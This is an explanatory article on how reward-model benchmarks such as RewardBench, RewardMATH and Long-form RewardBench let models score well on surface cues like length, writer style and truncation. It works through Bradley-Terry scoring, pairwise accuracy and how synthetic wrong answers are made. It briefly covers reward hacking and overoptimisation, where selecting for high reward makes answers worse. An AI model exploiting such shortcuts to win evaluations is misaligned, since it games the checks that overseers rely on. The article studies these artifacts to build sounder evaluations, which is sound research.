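# How easy synthetic wrong answers let reward models score well on surface cues

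## How reward models are tested on pairs of responses

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to track how good or how preferred the response is. Developers of language models want one because qualities such as helpfulness or the right tone are hard to write down as a formula, but a person comparing two answers can often say which is better. Developers collect these comparisons and train the reward model to reproduce them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer added to a language model turns the model's final internal state into a single number.

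Developers use the score in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N sampling avoids the computation of training by leaving the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers also rank sampled responses by score and keep the best as training data for a later model, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*. In each case the score replaces a human judgement, so if the reward model favours the wrong qualities, its errors carry over into the responses the system returns or the models trained with it.

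### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item *i* has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ be any number, positive or negative. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ (the one labelled better) and a rejected response $y_r$ (the one labelled worse), the probability that the chosen response wins becomes

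$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

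Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss to be minimised is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\big).$$

Both forms appear in the literature, and they are equal. The loss is about 0.05 if the chosen response leads by three points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and about 3.05 if the rejected response leads by three points, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The formula has no term for the reason the chosen response won. If chosen responses in the training data tend to be longer, a score that rises with length lowers the loss, and training pushes the score in that direction.

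### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test uses the same kind of data. A benchmark is a list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and it wins the pair if the chosen one comes out higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it wins. Four invented pairs show the arithmetic:

| Pair | Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Win? |
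|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | −1.5 | −3.0 | yes |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | no |

Three wins out of four make 75%. Guessing would give 50% on average, so the useful range is 50% to 100%. Margins don't matter, so the narrow win on pair 2 counts as much as the wide one on pair 1. The measure compares scores only within a prompt, so the chosen response in pair 3 can score lower than the rejected response in pair 1 without affecting the result. A win also counts the same whether the reward model marked the rejected response down for a factual error or for a missing bullet list.

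In most of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues compare one correct response with three incorrect ones instead of just one, which lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing to 25%. Some newer reward models write out a comparison and then name a winner, without giving a numerical score. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models in *RightDiff* and also report the percentage of pairs it gets right.

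A reward model's accuracy on pairs is a reasonable guide to how well it will work in best-of-N sampling, but a poor guide to how well it will work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average score on their benchmark and the quality of the responses it picked. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. One reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 trained a policy to an average of 60.2 on a set of downstream tasks, while another with a score of 72.9 raised the same starting policy only from 54.1 to 54.5. They attributed the gap mainly to the second reward model being built from a different base model than the policy. This limitation is separate from the question of whether reward models can score well on the pairs by using surface cues.

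### Why benchmark makers manufacture wrong answers

An obvious way to label pairs is to show people two responses and ask which is better, but people disagree. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, points out that this disagreement limits accuracy on older human-preference test sets to roughly 60–70%. A reward model that scores 68% on such a set may already be as good as the labels allow, and a further gain could come from fitting the habits of particular labellers. Long or technical answers add to the problem because raters often find them hard to evaluate, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

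Experts could settle many of these cases, but they are expensive and the work is slow. Malik and colleagues checked every example in the 183-prompt mathematics part of their benchmark by hand, because even strong language models were unreliable graders. In specialist fields, benchmark builders often reuse existing expert answers to save experts' time. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, uses the counsellor's original reply as the chosen response and a language model's reply as the rejected one, so annotators only need to confirm that ranking. Three annotators confirmed it in 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs they saw.

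A manufactured error avoids most of this trouble. Take a working program, plant a bug in it, and the original is the better answer by construction. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for the preference, and on such pairs a good reward model should be right every time. A rejected response made on purpose in this way is a synthetic negative. The main recipes are:

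- **Weaker model:** a less capable model answers the prompt, and its answer goes up against a stronger model's.
- **Truncation:** someone cuts a good response short.
- **Rule-based corruption:** a script swaps a name, changes a number or drops a constraint.
- **Minimal edit:** a small change to a high-quality response introduces one intended fault.
- **Request for errors:** an instruction tells a model to slip subtle mistakes into its answer.
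- **Altered prompt:** a model answers a slightly different question, and the benchmark files the answer under the original one.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, includes wrong answers made through corruption by rule and minimal edits. It also includes "natural negatives", the mistakes models make when trying to do the task properly. These are closer to what a reward model will score in use, but someone has to find them and confirm that they are wrong.

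The known label is also slightly less reliable than it seems. A model told to make a subtle factual error may fail to make one, or may make one that nobody can detect. Malik and colleagues built their factuality questions partly by requesting responses with errors. They then used one language model to sort the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and a second to pick the most accurate response from each set of four. The results conflicted on around 30% of the items, which the researchers discarded.

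The benchmark makers also compared rejected responses containing natural mistakes with those containing mistakes made on request. Sets built only from natural mistakes were the hardest for reward models, and the makers took this to suggest that reward models are "adept at picking up on induced errors". Requested mistakes may simply be more blatant, in which case a careful reader would also catch them sooner. Or the request may leave some trace in the wording that has little to do with the mistake. The comparison does not separate these explanations. The makers kept a mixture of both sources because natural mistakes alone yielded too few questions.

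### Surface cues, artifacts and shortcuts

A surface cue is a property of a response that one can detect without judging whether the response is right, such as its length, formatting, wording or fluency. Cues are harmless in themselves, since every response has some length and wording.

A cue becomes an artifact when it predicts the label because of how the data were made. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a study of text classifiers, give a formal version of the statistical half of this. With $Y$ for the label and $A$ for some attribute of the text, they count a label and attribute as an artifact whenever

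$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y).$$

Each pair has one chosen response, so a response picked at random has a 50% chance of being the chosen one. If the longer response is chosen in 70% of pairs, knowing that a response is the longer one raises that chance to 70%, so length satisfies the definition.

The inequality alone is too broad, however, because some attributes predict the label for good reason. In a review of sentiment, the word "wonderful" goes with a positive label because the label is about sentiment. Length can also predict the label for good reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) draws on findings that reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, and concludes that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects content. The definition above therefore needs its second half, "because of how the data were made". Chen and colleagues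 make a similar distinction between differences within a pair. They call a difference material if it bears on factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit constraint, and immaterial if it concerns length, decoration or filler, unless the prompt asked for it. For example, length is a material difference when the prompt asks for 50 words and one reply has 400.

A shortcut is a scoring rule the reward model has learned that relies on a surface cue instead of the quality the model is meant to judge. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on training reward models to resist shortcuts, lists length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the common sources of shortcuts.

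### Three separate claims

It is easy to slide from "the wrong answers in this benchmark are shorter" to "reward models do well on it by counting words". There are three claims here, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The cue is present in the data.
2. A given reward model uses the cue.
3. The reported score is higher because of it.

Suppose the prompt is "How many days does a leap year have?", the chosen response is "A leap year has 366 days, because February gains a day" (11 words), and the rejected response is "A leap year has 364 days" (6 words). If the right answer is longer in every pair in the benchmark, the first claim is true even before anyone runs a reward model.

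We can test three reward models with very simple rules, and then lengthen the rejected response to "A leap year has 364 days, and one comes round every four years or so" (15 words), which is still wrong.

| Reward model | Rule | Original scores (chosen, rejected) | Scores after lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length model | a tenth of a point per word | 1.1, 0.6 | 1.1, 1.5 |
| Answer model | 5 points for "366" | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
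| Mixed model | the sum of both rules | 6.1, 0.6 | 6.1, 1.5 |

All three models rank the original pair correctly, so pairwise accuracy does not distinguish them. Length predicts the label perfectly, but the answer model never uses it, so a cue can predict the label without affecting the model's scores. The mixed model does use length, as the rise from 0.6 to 1.5 shows, but it would have ranked the pair correctly anyway, so a model can use a cue without its accuracy depending on it. Only the length model's reported accuracy depends on length.

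Ravuru and Srivastava found the same gap in real classifiers. They worked mainly with natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They had a language model propose surface patterns as small pieces of code, then used statistical tests to select the ten that best predicted labels in the training data. To test whether a trained classifier relied on a pattern, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed.

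One of the ten patterns was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, so the odds of the associated label were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it. Neither of the two classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on it. After training on the same data, BERT relied on the other nine patterns and RoBERTa on six of those. These are small, older text classifiers, so the counts are weak evidence of how many cues a current reward model would use. But the unused pattern is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a pattern just because it predicts the label in the data.

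Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first, purely statistical stage on the pairs in RewardBench 2. In the subset that tests whether a response stays on topic, length and formatting distinguished the rejected responses from the chosen ones. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the chosen response. This is weaker evidence of a surface cue than it looks, because that subset tests whether a response declines, and only the apology is a surface feature. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests. They did not score any reward models at this stage, so these findings bear only on the first claim.

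## When the right and wrong responses come from different writers

The easiest way to get an inferior answer is to take it from another writer, usually a weaker model, because nobody then has to plan the errors. But writers also differ in style. One model restates the question before answering, while another replies in a single line. A mathematician skips algebra that a chatbot writes out in full. If one writer supplies every chosen response and another supplies every rejected one, anything that distinguishes their prose also predicts the label. A reward model could then get 100% on these pairs by identifying the writer, without assessing the quality of the answers.

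### Strong models against weak ones

The Chat section of RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, is the simplest example of this method. Its 358 pairs test whether a reward model can tell a thorough, correct reply from a poor one. The responses come from two existing collections, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval ranks chat models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a language model judge prefers their answer to a reference model's. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10.

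| Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo (win rate 97.7%) | Alpaca 7B (26.5%) |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.7%) | Guanaco 13B (52.6%) |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B (95.0%) | Davinci-003 (50.0%) |
| MT-Bench Easy | 28 | any model's answer rated 10 | any model's answer rated 1 |
| MT-Bench Medium | 40 | any model's answer rated 9 | any model's answer rated 2 to 5 |

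In each AlpacaEval subset, one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, so the writer alone reveals the label. The MT-Bench subsets have a more mixed set of writers on each side because responses were selected by rating. In the easy subset, Vicuna 7B, a small open model, wrote both chosen and rejected responses, although GPT-4 and Claude wrote only chosen ones.

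Lambert and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and removed about 10% of the MT-Bench completions. They noticed that the completions GPT-4 rated very low were often gibberish or repetitive text. A reward model can mark down a repetitive reply for the repetition alone, whatever the question was.

The seven open reward models with the highest overall scores got between 96.9% and 99.4% on these Chat pairs, but only 57% to 77% on the benchmark's Chat Hard section, where the two responses in many pairs are similar in style.

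As in the leap-year example, high scores don't prove that the reward models used a shortcut. Alpaca 7B's answers are often worse than GPT-4 Turbo's, and a careful person judging only content would also choose GPT-4 Turbo's answer nearly every time.

One subset offers a partial check on the effect of length. Lambert and colleagues knew that reward models tend to favour long answers, so they looked for two models with very different win rates whose answers had almost the same average length. Llama 2 Chat 70B averages 1,790 characters and Guanaco 13B averages 1,774. Across the whole benchmark, they aimed for chosen responses that were similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, and they charted the average length of both for every subset.

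However, averages can hide a strong cue. If the chosen response is 20 characters longer in nine pairs and 180 characters shorter in the tenth, the average lengths are equal, but the longer response is still right 90% of the time. Lambert and colleagues wrote that the question needed more detailed statistical tests.

Still, comparing the length-matched subset with AlpacaEval Hard is informative. The gap in win rate between the two writers is similar in both, at 40 and 45 points, so quality alone should not make either subset much harder than the other.

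| Scored by | AlpacaEval Easy | AlpacaEval Hard | AlpacaEval Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 100.0% | 97.9% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted to judge | 98.5% | 99.5% | 80.5% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 99.0% | 96.8% | 41.1% |

FsfairX and Starling score almost as well when the average lengths match, so a simple preference for length is a poor explanation of their Chat scores. Some other trait of the stronger model's writing could still be helping them. The OpenAssistant model, a small reward model built on the text encoder DeBERTa, falls from 96.8% to 41.1%. With 95 pairs, that is not clearly different from guessing. Length is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the subsets also have different writers, and the model may be penalising something else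 in Llama 2 Chat's style. On the pairs of GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca, all five reward models looked equally good.

### Drawing both responses from one pool

A natural remedy is to collect answers from many models, so that any model can supply either the right or the wrong response. This weakens the cue but doesn't remove it, because some models give good answers more often than others.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, gathered responses from more than 15 models and kept those of at least 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In four of the five subsets, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. The researchers then picked one response at random as the chosen one, matched it with three that scored lower, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the chosen response above all three. In the fifth subset,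 mathematical reasoning, they used a rule-based check to label solutions right or wrong and paired each right solution with one wrong one.

A large share of the chosen responses still came from proprietary models, while the rejected ones came mostly from smaller models. Huang and colleagues explain that the format contributed to this, because a chosen response has to beat three others and weaker models seldom do. The chosen and rejected responses also differed in length.

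| Subset | Average length, chosen (tokens) | Average length, rejected (tokens) | Chosen longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |

Huang and colleagues argue that the surplus of short rejected responses doesn't necessarily indicate a bias towards verbosity, because detail is part of quality in long-form writing. That is a fair point, but language models acting as judges are known to be swayed by length, and they picked the winners in the four subsets with large length gaps. Where a rule checked correctness, the gap is 5%. This difference hints that the judges' bias contributed to the larger gaps, but it is weak evidence because extra detail also improves a maths solution less than an essay.

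These cues did not make the benchmark easy. The best of the 20 or more reward models tested scored 74.9% overall. Guessing would score 25% on the four subsets with three rejected responses.

Even when every response is correctly labelled right or wrong, knowing which model wrote it helps predict the label, and some published figures show how much. *AceMath* (2024) describes a family of mathematics models and a reward model trained to rank their solutions. To train the reward model, its developers sampled four solutions per problem from each of 14 language models and labelled them right or wrong by comparing final answers with a reference. The 14 include Llama 3.1 8B, which solves 51.9% of the problems in MATH, a standard dataset of hard mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5 72B, which solves 83.1%.

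If each of these two models writes 1,000 solutions and succeeds at those rates, together they produce 1,350 right solutions, 62% of them by Qwen, and 650 wrong ones, 74% of them by Llama. If we then pair a right solution with a wrong one at random, ignoring differences between problems, Qwen wrote the right one and Llama the wrong one in 46% of pairs. The reverse is true in 10%, and the same model wrote both solutions in the rest. A reward model that recognised the writers, chose Qwen's solution over Llama's, and guessed when the writer was the same would be right about 68% of the time without checking any mathematics. Mixing the writers therefore helps, since in RewardBench's AlpacaEval pairs a reward model could score 100% by recognising the writer alone.

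### People against machines

For each of the 447 maths pairs in RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues took a problem from the MATH dataset and used its human-written reference solution as the chosen response. The rejected response is a wrong solution by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, taken from PRM800K, a dataset from earlier research on checking mathematical reasoning step by step.

The human solutions are short and the GPT-4 solutions are longer, so the shorter response tends to be right. This fits the benchmark's general policy of not letting chosen responses be longer than rejected ones, which would stop a reward model from scoring well just by favouring longer responses. But a consistent length difference in either direction is a cue, so a reward model that favours shorter responses can choose correctly in these pairs without judging whether the solutions are right.

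A reward model with no mathematical ability should score about 50% on these pairs, yet several scored far lower. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model scored 4.3%, and Beaver 7B v1.0, an early open reward model from the PKU-Alignment group, scored 8.7%. Starling-RM-7B scored 34.9%, despite scoring 98.0% on Chat. The DeBERTa model ranked 428 of the 447 pairs the wrong way round, so reversing its rankings would give 95.7%. It was therefore separating right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, but preferring the wrong ones. A model that could detect mathematical errors should penalize them, so this one was almost certainly responding to the way the solutions were written.

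Some of the high scores look suspicious for the same reason. Another OpenAssistant reward model, oasst-rm-2.1, has 1.4 billion parameters and scored 95.1% on the maths pairs, while GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same pairs, scored 72.5%. On RewardBench's code pairs, where the right and wrong programs are nearly identical, oasst-rm-2.1 scored between 49% and 68%, depending on the programming language. It seems more likely that such a small model's preferences happen to match the style of the human solutions than that it has excellent mathematical judgement and almost no ability to find bugs.

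Lambert and colleagues gave these pairs the same weight as all the code pairs together, so they make up half of the Reasoning score and one-ninth of the overall RewardBench score. If oasst-rm-2.1 had scored at chance on them, its overall score of 69.5 would have been about 5 points lower. Lambert and colleagues did list possible spurious correlations in the format of the reasoning pairs among the benchmark's limitations.

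Later benchmarks use the same pairing. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took 116 school-level maths problems that GPT-4o had failed and paired the dataset's own solutions with GPT-4o's wrong ones. They also paired reference programs for 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. The counselling benchmark PRMB likewise pairs responses written by people with responses from a language model. A judge or reward model could use the difference between writers as a cue in all of these sets, though none of this shows that one did.

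### RewardMATH's repair

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) criticised RewardBench's maths pairs because the chosen and rejected solutions look different, and because each chosen solution is compared with only one rejected solution, which covers few of the ways a solution can be wrong.

Kim and colleagues plotted the number of steps in each solution to show how the right and wrong solutions differ in appearance. They attributed the difference to people skipping steps that a machine writes out. They also cited findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect. Those errors need not carry over to the pairs, because a solution can have a mislabeled step and still have a wrong final answer. But if a fifth of the pairs did have their labels reversed, a reward model that judged the mathematics perfectly would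 score about 80%, and the leading model's 98.7% would be a reason for suspicion.

Their replacement, RewardMATH, changes both features. GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution so its steps resemble those of a machine-generated one, and the reward model must score this version above nine wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong solutions come from 14 open and proprietary models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test another scoring method.

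*AceMath* contrasts reward model scores of over 95% on RewardBench's maths pairs with about 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Kim and colleagues report that the ranking changed too, with oasst-rm-2.1, one of the top models on the RewardBench pairs, falling below Beaver 7B v2.0, which had been last.

When Kim and colleagues used reward models to improve a policy's answers, RewardMATH scores also correlated strongly with the results, while scores on the old pairs had little or no correlation. In best-of-N sampling, models that scored well on RewardBench, including oasst-rm-2.1, often suffered quickly from overoptimisation, in which selecting harder for a high reward score makes the selected answers worse. These findings support the new benchmark as a whole, but they don't show which of the two changes was responsible for the improvement.

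Even after the rewriting, the writers differ, because GPT-4 wrote up all the correct solutions and a mixture of models wrote the wrong ones. A reward model could still score better by favouring GPT-4's style, even when correct and wrong solutions have similar step counts.

### How much of the fall comes from having nine rivals

The drop from 95% to 30% can't be attributed entirely to shortcuts, because RewardMATH is also scored more strictly. To get a problem right, a model has to score the correct solution above one wrong solution on RewardBench, but above all nine wrong solutions on RewardMATH. Guessing would get 50% on RewardBench's pairs and 10% on RewardMATH.

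Let $p$ be a reward model's pairwise accuracy on RewardMATH's solutions, measured against one wrong solution at a time. If the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of winning all of them would be

$$P(\text{beats all nine}) = p^9.$$

A pairwise accuracy of 95% then gives $0.95^9$, or about 63%, and 88% gives about 32%. So the format alone could account for 32 of the 65 points, and a loss of about seven points in pairwise accuracy would produce the rest.

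The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same score for the right solution. A high score for that solution helps in every comparison. Random guessing would rank the right solution first 10% of the time, but assuming independence predicts $0.5^9$, or 0.2%. A more realistic assumption is that the scores of right and wrong solutions follow normal distributions with the same spread, with a higher average for the right ones.

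| Pairwise accuracy | Beats all nine, if comparisons are independent | Beats all nine, if scores are normally distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 77% |
| 88% | 32% | 56% |
| 73% | 6% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 10% |

If scores are normally distributed, a result of 30% on RewardMATH corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 73%. A reward model that started at 95% would have lost 22 points for reasons other than the number of competing answers, about three times the loss calculated by assuming independent comparisons.

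However its scores are distributed, a reward model that wins 30% of problems must lose at least one of the nine comparisons in each of the other 70%. Its pairwise accuracy can therefore be no higher than $1 - 0.7/9$, or about 92%. A model that scores more than 95% on RewardBench's pairs and 30% on RewardMATH must have done at least about three points worse on the new solutions, so the format explains only part of the fall.

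The change in ranking is stronger evidence than the fall in scores. Adding wrong responses to each problem lowers every model's score, but it doesn't easily move the lowest-ranked model above one of the highest-ranked. If oasst-rm-2.1 had kept its pairwise accuracy of 95.1%, it would have lost 4.9% of its comparisons. With nine comparisons per problem, it would have failed at most 44% of problems and scored at least 56%.

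Prompted judges also have a problem unrelated to who wrote the solutions. Kim and colleagues found that most language models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero on RewardMATH when they graded solutions one at a time, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade. A tie doesn't count as a win, so a judge can score below the 10% expected from guessing.

To separate the two effects, we can keep RewardMATH's solutions but compare them in pairs. Findeis and colleagues did this for 483 problems, matching each correct solution with one of its nine wrong ones, drawn at random, so guessing is again right 50% of the time. RewardBench's maths pairs also have one wrong solution each, so the number of wrong solutions can't explain any difference in accuracy between the two sets.

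However, Findeis and colleagues tested prompted language-model judges, so their results don't measure how far the scores of trained reward models would fall. The judges also started well below a near-perfect score. On RewardBench's maths pairs, Lambert and colleagues had measured GPT-4 Turbo at 67.3% and GPT-3.5 at 40.6%. A judge's score also depends on its prompt. On another of Findeis and colleagues' tests, about long factual answers, GPT-4o scored 63% with a simple prompt and 78% with a more elaborate one. Measuring the effect on trained reward models would require running the same models on RewardBench's pairs and on pairs drawn from RewardMATH.

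Even that would not isolate the effect of the writer, because RewardMATH replaced the wrong solutions as well as the right ones, and errors from 14 models may be harder to catch than errors from one. Kim and colleagues did mix the chosen solutions of one benchmark with the rejected solutions of the other. They concluded that similar-looking solutions make a test harder to exploit and that including several wrong solutions per problem makes it more reliable.

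The same adjustment applies to other benchmarks with several rejected responses. In Long-form RewardBench's writing subset, the best reward model scored the preferred response above all three rejected ones 83.1% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, that would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of about 94%, which is much closer to the older Chat scores than 83.1% is.

### Text from the reward model's own base model

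In all these cases the cue lies in the two texts, so it is the same for every reward model. In their work on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report a preference that also depends on the reward model. They found that reward models lean towards text from their own base model, the language model that developers trained further to make the reward model. For example, a reward model built on Llama would tend to score Llama's answers somewhat higher.

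A Llama-based reward model that favors Llama's text gets higher accuracy when Llama wrote the chosen responses, without judging any better, and lower accuracy when Llama wrote the rejected ones. Detecting this effect requires scoring the same pairs with reward models built on different base models, because counting words or headings in the responses wouldn't reveal it.

The older RewardBench results show no clear sign that reward models favor responses from a model with the same base, although Lambert and colleagues didn't design the benchmark to test this. Llama 2 Chat wrote the chosen responses in the length-matched Chat subset. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, which is built on Llama 2, scored 98.9% on that subset, while Mixtral 8x7B and StableLM 2 12B, which have other bases, both scored 100%. A small advantage wouldn't be visible in scores this close to the maximum.

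A GPT-4 model wrote the wrong solutions in the maths pairs, so GPT-4 judges should do worse than others if they favour text from their own family. GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.3%, between Claude 3 Opus at 61.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 88.5%, so the results fit no simple pattern. The judges also differ in mathematical ability, which could easily hide a modest preference. A cleaner test would train reward models from different base models on the same data, then use pairs in which each base model's text appears equally often as the chosen and the rejected response.

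## Truncated and deliberately damaged responses

Benchmark makers can avoid most differences between writers by using a damaged copy of the chosen response as the rejected one. The two texts then share most of their wording and differ mainly in the damage, which one can often spot without understanding the question.

### What each edit leaves behind

Suppose the prompt is "A shop sells pens in packs of 3, at £2 a pack. Mira wants 12 pens. How much does she pay?" and the correct response is "Mira needs 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. Each pack costs £2. She pays 4 × 2 = £8. The answer is £8." The table shows six ways of damaging the correct response, each with a very simple rule that would pick it over the damaged version.

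| Edit | Damaged response | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Mira needs 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. Each pack costs £2. She pays 4 × | Choose the response that ends with a full stop |
| Deleted sentence | Each pack costs £2. She pays 4 × 2 = £8. The answer is £8. | Choose the longer response |
| Shuffled sentences | The answer is £8. She pays 4 × 2 = £8. Each pack costs £2. Mira needs 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | Choose the response whose last sentence starts "The answer is" |
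| Swapped number | Mira needs 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. Each pack costs £2. She pays 4 × 2 = £8. The answer is £9. | Choose the response whose last two amounts agree |
| Swapped name | Mira needs 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. Each pack costs £2. Tom pays 4 × 2 = £8. The answer is £8. | Choose the response whose names all appear in the prompt |
| Error on request | Mira needs 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. Importantly, each pack definitely costs £3. She pays 4 × 3 = £12. The answer is £12. | Choose the response without "importantly" or "definitely" |

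None of these rules involves working out what 12 pens cost. Someone might really make a mistake like this: "Mira wants to buy 12 pens in all. Each pen costs £2. She pays 12 × 2 = £24. The answer is £24." All six rules fail on this response because it is as long as the correct one, its sentences are complete and in order, its amounts agree, and it has no strange names or emphasis. A reward model that had learned only these rules would score 100% on the damaged responses and no better than chance on mistakes like this one.

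Truncation leaves the most surface cues. The text is shorter, its last sentence breaks off, and the final answer is missing. Cutting at the end of a sentence avoids the broken sentence, but the text is still shorter and still lacks a final answer. A truncated response may also lack the end marker, the special token a language model writes when it has finished. Whether a reward model can use that cue depends on the code that prepares the text for scoring, because some chat formats add the marker to every response, including truncated ones.

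A missing answer is a real fault, so a reward model should penalise it, but a text search for "The answer is" detects it equally well.

Deleting a sentence shortens the text and can leave later sentences referring to things that are missing. In the example, "She" no longer refers to anyone and the 4 is unexplained. But deleting "Each pack costs £2" would do little harm, because the prompt already gives the price. A script that deletes sentences at random will therefore produce some rejected responses that are about as good as the chosen ones.

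Shuffling a response keeps every word, so rules based on length or vocabulary can't detect it. The order is still detectably wrong, and a language model would also assign the shuffled text a lower probability. Fluency audits are based on this drop in probability.

A swapped number or name usually contradicts something elsewhere in the response. The inconsistency is a real error, but finding it is much easier than solving the problem. Replacing every £8 with £9 would make the amounts agree, but the response would then contain 4 × 2 = £9, which can be caught with basic arithmetic.

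### Errors written on request

A model asked to add an error can adjust the rest of the response to fit, as in the £12 example, so a consistency check may find nothing. A reward model might still detect the error from its wording, such as unusual emphasis or hedging. The benchmark RM-Bench also includes responses with injected errors.

*DebugBench* (2024) tests how well language models repair programs, using bugs planted by GPT-4. Its makers inspected samples by hand, partly to check that the bugs came without obvious clues, such as a comment marking the bug's location. A reward model could use such a comment to identify the faulty program without understanding the code. They also found bugs that fitted the requested category but would be unlikely in practice.

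If asking a model for a bad response left an obvious trace in ordinary prose, reward models should find that response easy to reject. RewardBench's Chat Hard section allows a rough check. It includes 47 pairs from LLMBar, a collection of trick questions, in which GPT-4 wrote the rejected response after being told to be unhelpful. The rejected responses in LLMBar's three other adversarial subsets were produced in other ways, such as by answering a similar prompt. Lambert and colleagues compare nine models on these four subsets. Five scored highest on the subset with deliberately unhelpful responses, but three scored lowest on it, including ArmoRM, the best reward model overall, which scored 66.0% there.

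This doesn't suggest a surface cue that every reward model uses. But LLMBar filtered and modified its examples to keep them difficult, which may have removed the most obvious cases. Asking a model for wrong answers without that filtering could leave more of these cases.

### Cutting both responses short

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead truncated both responses in every training pair, keeping the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs using the standard Bradley-Terry method, starting from Gemma 2B, a small language model, and tested them on RewardBench.

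Three of the four training sets Qi and colleagues used contain mostly responses by language models. The fourth, SHP, has responses and preference labels from people. The researchers added it to check whether their results came from the way language models write, one token at a time.

| Training set | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
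| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Discarding half of each response barely lowered accuracy in three cases and raised it by six points in the fourth. With a quarter of each response, the models trained on Skywork and SHP data still scored within about six points of their full-length results.

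RLHFlow's six-point gain comes from RewardBench's Reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while the other three sections moved by about 2.5 points or less. Half of the Reasoning score comes from maths pairs, where the right answer tends to be shorter, so training on shorter texts might have raised the score by changing the model's preference for length, without improving its mathematics. Separate scores for maths and code would help settle this, but Qi and colleagues give only the section total.

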